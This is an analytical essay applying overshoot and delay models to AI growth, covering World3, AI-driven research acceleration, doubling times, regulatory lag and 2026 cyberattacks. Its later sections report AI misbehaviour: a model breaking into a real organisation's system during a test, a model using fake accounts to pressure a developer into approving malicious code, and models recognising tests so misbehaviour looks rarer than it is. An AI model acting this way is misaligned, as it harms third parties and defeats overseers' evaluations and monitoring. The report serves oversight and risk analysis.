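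Supporters of the model have noticed the problem. In November 2025, Bardi's *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* presented the recalibrated curves as a cliff "right in front of us". Two months later, Bardi's newsletter carried a guest post by Berndt Warm (2026), *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*. Warm ran the recalibrated model himself and got the same graphs, with a significant slump in 2025 or earlier. He acknowledged that no such slump had occurred.

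Warm blamed economic data distorted by the Covid-19 pandemic. He then adjusted one parameter, the original stock of resources, until the model's industrial output matched world production of motor vehicles. The best match was 1.55 trillion tonnes, 19 percent more than the 1.3 trillion in the recalibrated model, and it put the industrial peak at about the present. But he could not distinguish between three values for the stock using the vehicle data, and he thought the answer would depend on production from 2026 to 2028. He also extrapolated from records of fossil fuel use and got 1.8 trillion tonnes or more, which would presumably delay the peak further.

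In 2014 analysts put the peak at about 2015, in 2023 at about 2023, and in 2026 at about 2026. These shifting dates count against the standard run's timing and against anyone who used it to set a date, but they don't rule out a later collapse. By Warm's reading, industrial output in the doubled-resources run peaks only in about 2035. But if supporters can enlarge the resource stock every time a peak fails to appear, the missing peaks will never count against the model. For the next test to be fair, they would have to fix the size of the stock in advance.

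### Prices, substitution and sensitivity

Economists had doubted the model's treatment of resources from the start. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that as a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it and find substitutes. He also expected pollution to bring stricter regulation and higher taxes. World3 has no prices. Turner replies that it doesn't need them, because the team based its equations on how economies had responded to scarcity, and prices are only the mechanism for that response.

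Herrington replies differently, arguing that prices often leave out the damage. She cites research showing that taxes do not fully reflect the social cost of pollution and resource depletion, and that indirect subsidies for fossil fuels amount to 6.4 percent of world output. This is a good answer on pollution, which has no price unless a government sets one, but a weaker one on resources, because companies own and sell them and profit from finding more. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run had assumed. Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, came to expect that pollution would end growth before scarcity did. The economists seem to have been right about resource scarcity, which causes the collapse in the standard run, but this does little to weaken the doubled-resources run, in which pollution causes it.

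Other critics, including a group at the University of Sussex, thought the model underestimated invention. The model's defenders point to the comprehensive technology scenario, where technology improves by 4 percent a year and output still declines eventually because the technology becomes so expensive. Herrington considers this rate highly optimistic, since it should cut pollution emissions to 48 percent below their 2000 level by 2040, but actual carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising. The decline in output also depends on the model's assumptions about the cost of technology, so a critic who expects cheaper technology has no reason to accept that output would decline.

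William Nordhaus objected to the method in 1973, describing it as measurement without data, and criticized the model again in 1992. Turner responds that Nordhaus judged the equations in isolation. In Turner's view, the equations have to reproduce population, food, industry and pollution together, so a serious flaw in one sector should show up in the others. This does constrain the model, but it doesn't expose every serious flaw, since large errors in the birth and death rates did not show up in the population curve.

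The last objection is that small changes in the parameters can produce very different futures. In the 1970s, Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three industrial parameters by 10 percent from 1970 onwards and got markedly different curves. Turner repeated the experiment and found that the changes only delayed the collapse. Industrial output per person stayed flat for decades and then fell. When he made unconventional oil and gas easier to extract, the collapse again came later, by one to two decades, and was steeper. These results support the shape of the curves but undermine their dates. If a 10 percent change in three numbers can move the collapse by decades, no one should have expected the model to predict whether it would begin in 2015.

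### What carries over to AI

World3's record is a good reason not to dismiss a warning because people laugh at it. Vaclav Smil, a well-known writer on energy, called the project "an exercise in misinformation and obfuscation", as Hayes recounts in American Scientist. The false claim that the book had predicted a collapse by 2000 spread so far that the United Nations Environment Programme repeated it in 2002. Yet the model's standard run followed the main trends fairly well for at least thirty years. The mockery was a poor guide to the model's quality, and it may be an equally poor guide to warnings about AI.

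World3's fit to the data can't show that a warning about AI is true. To count as evidence, the fit would have to be more likely in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe, and there is no obvious reason why it would be. The model has no variable for AI, and the data concern things like harvests, births and carbon dioxide. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, which leaves the odds that AI is dangerous roughly unchanged.

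World3's fit with the data is one case, chosen because it went well, so it can't establish that people tend to underestimate long-range warnings, just as Ehrlich's failed famine predictions can't establish the opposite. Testing either claim would require a sample of past warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Pessimists Archive does make one fair demand, that anyone who predicts catastrophe should say how long the world must go on before they admit they were wrong. Quiggin's 5 percent test did this for World3, and a warning about AI would be more useful with a similar test.

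Writers on AI mainly want to borrow the overshoot from World3, and sometimes the collapse after it, but the data checks cover only the growth that comes before the overshoot. The record of the Newfoundland cod is better evidence for the rest of the pattern because it includes the growth, the late correction and the fall.

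## The reinforcing loops behind AI growth

Overshoot begins with growth, the part of the pattern that researchers have measured best in AI. Two reinforcing loops drive much of this growth. In one, AI companies spend what they earn on computers that make their models more capable. In the other, they increasingly use those models to do research for the next ones.

### Revenue, chips and capability

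In the commercial loop, the stock is computing power. A company sells access to its models, spends the income and its investors' money on chips and data centres, trains a more capable model on them, and sells that model to more customers. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company grew faster than before.

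One full turn of this loop takes years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and training a model then adds several months. Companies have grown faster than this by raising money ahead of revenue and using existing chips. Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic could expand by taking a larger share.

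The computing used to train the leading models grows 5-fold a year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest training runs will use a share of the world's supply that roughly doubles every year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Some of the growth has come from longer runs, which are also limited. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that training runs for the leading models will reach that length around 2027. After that, growth will depend more on how fast the world can make chips, and on power and finance.

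### AI doing AI research

In the research loop, the stock is the quality of AI software: the algorithms, training methods and tools a company has accumulated. Better software provides more and better research labour, which improves the software again. The length of a cycle depends on what is being improved. In the examples in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a new way of printing chips takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and a change to the program that an AI agent runs inside can take seconds. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

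The most detailed outside study of this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview employees and examine internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

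Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The loop is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain.

Reports from OpenAI also show uneven gains. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 percent of complex tasks on the code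 that runs finished models.

Bottlenecks can greatly reduce how much a large gain in one task speeds up research overall. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding would only double the pace of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that Anthropic's large rise in code output implies a much smaller rise in research speed. Judgment may be one such bottleneck. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

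### Measured doubling times

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6 months (90 percent interval) |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 2012–2023 | About 8 months | 5 to 14 months (95 percent interval) |
| Length of tasks AI agents can complete | Since 2023 | 4.2 months | 3.4 to 5.2 months (95 percent interval) |

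Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4- to 6-fold a year. To get this figure, it estimates how many calculations went into each leading model and fits a trend to the top five. This is the most reliable of the three figures because calculations are a physical quantity that anyone can count in principle.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 test results for language models and estimated how much less computing later models needed to reach the same score. The estimate has a wide interval because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models. The data also end before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so the current rate could be quite different.

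The third figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

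METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days, the figure in the table, from METR's data file as of October 2026. By then the tasks were too easy for the best agents, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the new doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The drop from 129 days may mean that growth is speeding up, but the new figure is still within the interval for the old one.

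The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would multiply every horizon by the same amount and so leave the doubling time unchanged.

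A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the doubling time, but Naam found that between June and October OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If this holds up, METR's doubling time is too short for messy real work.

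### Percentages and the choice of scale

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That rise amounts to one doubling about every three months, but the growth can't stay exponential, because at that pace the score would pass 100 percent about four months later.

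The same results look different on other scales. The success rate rose 16-fold, the failure rate fell by only 40 percent, from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, and the odds of success, which have no upper limit, rose 27-fold. All three descriptions are fair, so the score alone cannot show whether the underlying ability grew exponentially.

Ord gives chess as another example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Epoch AI's index of general capability has also risen linearly, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in late 2024.

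Time horizons have no upper limit, but the same proportional gain may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that task difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. As Ord points out, an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at this kind of task, not that it is infinitely intelligent.

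### When growth is faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the doubling times shrink quickly enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the quantity in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation must stop describing reality before that date.

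Whether the research loop can produce such growth depends on a race between two effects. A standard equation from the economics of innovation is:

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. λ measures the return on extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research labour. E is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

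Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in finite time. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A increases.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate this with estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes growth about 31 percent faster. They start with a growth rate that would double quality every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. Because the rate rises, the first four doublings take 3.9, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.8 months, and infinitely many doublings take less than 17 months in total.

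Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not a forecast. Small changes in the exponents matter a great deal. If λ and β were swapped, each doubling would take 31 percent longer than the last. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output. Ord describes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β would then also have to be below 1 for the condition to hold. The condition is also harder to meet if people remain a bottleneck, because labour then grows more slowly than the software.

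METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter, because a one-time doubling of the pace shortens the doubling time, but growth stays exponential unless the pace keeps rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly twice the fastest pace before AI contributed much. She writes that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, and one year of faster progress is weak evidence that it will.

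### Two results on delay

The equation above assumes that an improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, a company first has to train, test and install the new model. Ord therefore treats the research loop as a series of separate turns and calls the length of a turn its generation time. If turn n takes a time T(n) and adds an amount G(n) to capability, capability reaches infinity in finite time only if both of these conditions hold:

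- T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … adds up to a finite total.
- G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + … grows without bound.

Suppose researchers are AIs whose speed doubles with each new generation of chips, an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the first turn of this loop takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many turns fit into four years. But if a turn can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains can't add up to infinity. Even if turns keep getting shorter, infinitely many may not fit into a finite time. For example, turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on take an infinite amount of time in total.

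Growth can be enormous even if every turn of the loop takes the same amount of time. If each turn adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 10 to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. Ord thinks it more plausible that each turn adds a fixed proportion of the current level and that the generation time falls toward some minimum. Growth would then speed up as the turns got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

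Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation. They assume that new software takes a time D to deploy, so today's research labour depends on the software of D ago:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) [k A(t − D)]^λ

The constant k converts software quality into labour. Over any period of length D, the labour term depends only on levels the software had reached by the start of the period. Those levels are finite, and the other factor can't cause an explosion by itself, so A is still finite at the end of the period. The same reasoning applies to each later period, so any fixed delay, however short, removes the finite-time explosion in this model.

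This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when λ is larger than β, growth still becomes so fast that no society could tell it from an explosion for long. The logarithm of A eventually multiplies by λ/β during every delay. With the same exponents as before and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, A takes about 6.4 months to go from 10 to 100, another 6.4 to reach 10,000, and another 6.4 to reach 100 million.

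### The same delay in two kinds of loop

In both results, delay slows AI down because it occurs in a reinforcing loop, where it postpones the growth that feeds further growth. Delay caused harm in the cod fishery because it occurred in a balancing loop and postponed the correction.

Suppose a stock doubles every six months when its output feeds back at once. Now let the output take a year to start contributing, so that dx/dt = g x(t − D). The steady growth rate s then satisfies:

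s = g e^(−sD)

With g = 2 ln 2 per year and D = 1 year, the solution is s = ln 2 per year, so the stock doubles once a year instead of twice.

If the one-year delay is in the balancing loop instead, the stock still doubles every six months and can reach four times its limit before the correction takes effect, by the growth-during-delay rule. With a one-year delay in both loops, it can reach only twice the limit.

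An overshoot argument about AI has to specify which delay it means. Slow data-centre construction and long training runs give people more time to respond, while slow detection of harm and slow regulation use up that time. AI that does AI research could make overshoot worse by speeding up the research loop, unless it also speeds up correction.

### Whether growth will bend in time

Most growth that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens near a ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. Much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it may stall on tasks that lack such a check. The failures on judgment and the modest horizons in real research fit this view, but they could be temporary.

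The measurements so far show no slowdown. METR reports that an S-curve fits its time horizons poorly for this reason, and that estimates of a ceiling from the early part of a curve vary wildly with small changes in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the Anthropic assessment as having found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence about where the ceiling lies, because an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential until it is fairly near its top.

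For overshoot, the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. Suppose a capability initially doubles every six months and follows the logistic equation toward a ceiling of 1,000 times its present level. It reaches 100 times the present level after about 3.4 years, only a month later than it would with no ceiling. If people lose the ability to correct AI systems at 100 times today's level, growth slows too late to prevent that loss. A ceiling of 50 times today's level would prevent it, because the capability would never reach the point where people lose control.

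## Delays in noticing AI harms and acting on them

The delay before a correction has three parts: noticing the harm (perception), deciding what to do (decision) and doing it (implementation). In the Newfoundland cod fishery, the delay in deciding did the most damage. The record for AI is shorter, but it already includes delays of months in noticing problems and of years in deciding and acting.

### Misjudging growth and accumulation

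In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Roughly two-thirds of participants gave estimates below a tenth of that.

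The errors had a regular form. A series that follows y = e^(bx) multiplies by e^b at each step, but participants answered as if it multiplied by α e^(βb), with α close to 1 and β typically below 0.2, according to Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). In the pollution example b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and expects an index of about 400. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that a longer series did not improve the estimates.

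The way data are presented affects how well people judge exponential growth. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that errors were considerably smaller when a series fell instead of rising, as land per person does when population grows. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves. A logarithmic axis, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, reduced the error.

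The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the bias affects what people will support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that Americans in March 2020 perceived the spread of the virus as roughly linear. When participants were warned about this mistake, they gave higher estimates of the growth and supported distancing more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described a country with about 1,000 cases growing by 26 percent a day. After 30 days it would have about a million cases, or about 13,000 if the government cut the growth to 9 percent a day. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases this would avoid. They did better when they saw doubling times instead of percentages, and when they were asked how much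 time the measures would gain, the median answer was correct.

METR's doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete implies sevenfold growth in a year. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect growth of about 50 percent. Analysts can avoid this underestimate by doing the calculation, so the bias probably matters most among voters and ministers, and for harms that nobody measures. Low guesses can also be right. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all real examples of exponential growth face a limited carrying capacity.

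People also misjudge stocks when they can see the flows clearly. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, used a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute. The store is fullest when departures overtake arrivals. In an earlier test of MIT graduate students, more than 90 percent could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. Many chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, as if a stock had to rise and fall with its flows. The mistake persisted when Cronin and colleagues tried simpler displays, more familiar settings and stronger incentives.

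Unrepaired software flaws accumulate in the same way. If AI tools find 300 flaws a month and programmers repair 200, the backlog grows by 100 a month. If the programmers increase their repairs by 40 percent, to 280 a month, the backlog still grows by 20 a month.

### Problems that AI companies found late

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover the contractors who test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging that would have exposed the fault. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published nine months into the gap, did not consider the contractors' platforms. Its staff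 later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that similar undetected problems existed.

A different incident on the same platforms shows how much of the delay can come from not noticing a problem. A few contractors found a way to use models outside their assigned work, and the loophole stayed open for several weeks. After an outsider told Anthropic, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

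A third case went unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test that should have been offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is fairly good evidence that no more incidents of this kind remain undiscovered.

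### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviews come even later. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low for its models as of 15 July. METR's response, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 20 October, 14 weeks after that date. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

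This review was fairly light and based on one document, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models were dangerous. But reassurance based on models' limited capability stops being valid as they become more capable. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows by about 70 percent in 14 weeks.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned AI that automates research. Published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but almost four months later, outsiders could still say only that this was plausible.

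METR had a similar problem with the February report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion in May, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field since its release. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about the model, but it can only come from months of use.

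Tests before release could give earlier warning if models behaved the same way in tests as in real use. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

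Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 0.5 percent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.4 percent. A successor that behaves identically but recognises 95 percent of tests will score about 0.7 percent. Misbehaviour will seem to have halved, though the rate in real tasks is still 5 percent. The cod fishery had a similar problem when better equipment kept catches per hour high while the fish disappeared.

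### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a well-documented case of slow decision-making and implementation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its most demanding rules are for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The main official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

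The table applies the growth-during-delay rule to the first group of high-risk duties, with T as the doubling time. One column uses the 5.2-month doubling time for the computing behind leading models. The other uses the nine-month doubling time for new AI computing capacity given by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Stage | Length | Growth if T is 5.2 months | Growth if T is 9 months |
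|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (April 2021 to August 2024) | 39 months | 180-fold | 20-fold |
| Implementation (August 2024 to December 2027) | 40 months | 210-fold | 22-fold |
| Both stages | 79 months | 37,000-fold | 440-fold |
| Postponement alone (August 2026 to December 2027) | 16 months | 8-fold | 3-fold |

These figures assume that growth continues at a constant rate until December 2027. Over so long a period, small errors in that rate greatly change the total growth, which ranges from 9,000-fold to 150,000-fold across the uncertainty interval for the 5.2-month figure.

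The choice of stock is a more serious problem. The high-risk duties are meant to protect people from unfair or faulty decisions, and the number of such decisions does not grow in step with computing power. Eurostat's surveys show that the share of EU businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. It grew about 2.5-fold in those four years, while training compute grew roughly 600-fold. Business use is also a crude measure of harm, but it is probably much closer to what the high-risk rules address than compute is.

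The calculation also counts from April 2021, as if AI had crossed a limit then, but the Commission was trying to act before serious harm occurred. If the harm becomes unacceptable only in 2029, the rules will be in time despite the delays, but if it became unacceptable in 2023, the overshoot lasts almost five years and only the growth in those years counts. Finally, the rule assumes that nothing else restrains the harm in the meantime. Europe already had laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety, and the Act's own bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025.

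The long decision had the advantage of letting lawmakers add rules for general-purpose models before the law passed. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models, and lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. If the law had passed quickly in 2021, it would have needed amending almost at once. The added rules began to apply in August 2025.

### The 2026 cyberattacks

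In cybersecurity, people saw the danger early. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that other developers would soon have models with similar hacking ability. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were already slowing preparations.

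The warnings concerned open-weight models above all, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor the users or cut them off. The strongest models are usually closed, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is also the time defenders have to prepare. Several groups have measured this lag:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
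- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the October figure for Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that the leading open-weight model was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

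If defenders need R months to prepare and the lag gives them W months, they are exposed for R − W months. At the midpoints of AISI's ranges, W fell from eight months to five and a half. A security team that needs eight months would have been ready just in time in 2025 and two and a half months late in 2026.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency attributed the rise to automated tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, so open-weight models were only part of the cause. Misuse had also begun earlier. The cases in a threat report by Anthropic (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026.

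The British report came up to 12 weeks after the rise began. Figures from Japan suggest how much a problem could grow in that time. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The monthly rate had increased about eightfold in roughly half a year. If it had grown smoothly, it would have doubled about every two months and grown about 2.6-fold in 12 weeks. But the increase may have been a single jump, and not all of the breaches involved AI.

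Delays in implementation are also a problem, because the fix for a software flaw can help attackers exploit it. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this benefits from every day between the published fix and the update. Defenders can shorten that interval without any new law.

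People still disagree about how much harm the attacks have done. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the alarm in April had been exaggerated and that the world would have coped even if Mythos's weights had been public. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that the worst disruption had so far been confined to companies running large digital products. The British agency's assessment partly supports him. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

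### Acting too early or too late

The British writer David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from unpaved roads.

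In system dynamics terms, people learn more about the harm as the stock grows, but they become less able to correct it. Collingridge advised governments to choose technologies and policies that would be easy to reverse if they turned out to be mistaken, rather than simply to act sooner.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so quickly that policymakers have to decide before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The report discusses early-warning systems and commitments that take effect only when a specified sign of danger appears. Such commitments shorten the decision stage because people debate the response in advance. They do not help anyone notice the danger sooner, and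 they fail if nobody can tell whether a model shows the specified sign.

A simple calculation shows how growth affects the choice. Suppose a precaution costs C, and the danger is real with probability p. If people wait for proof and the danger is real, they pay for the precaution anyway and suffer an extra loss L. Acting now costs C and waiting costs p(C + L) on average, so acting now is cheaper when:

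p / (1 − p) > C / L

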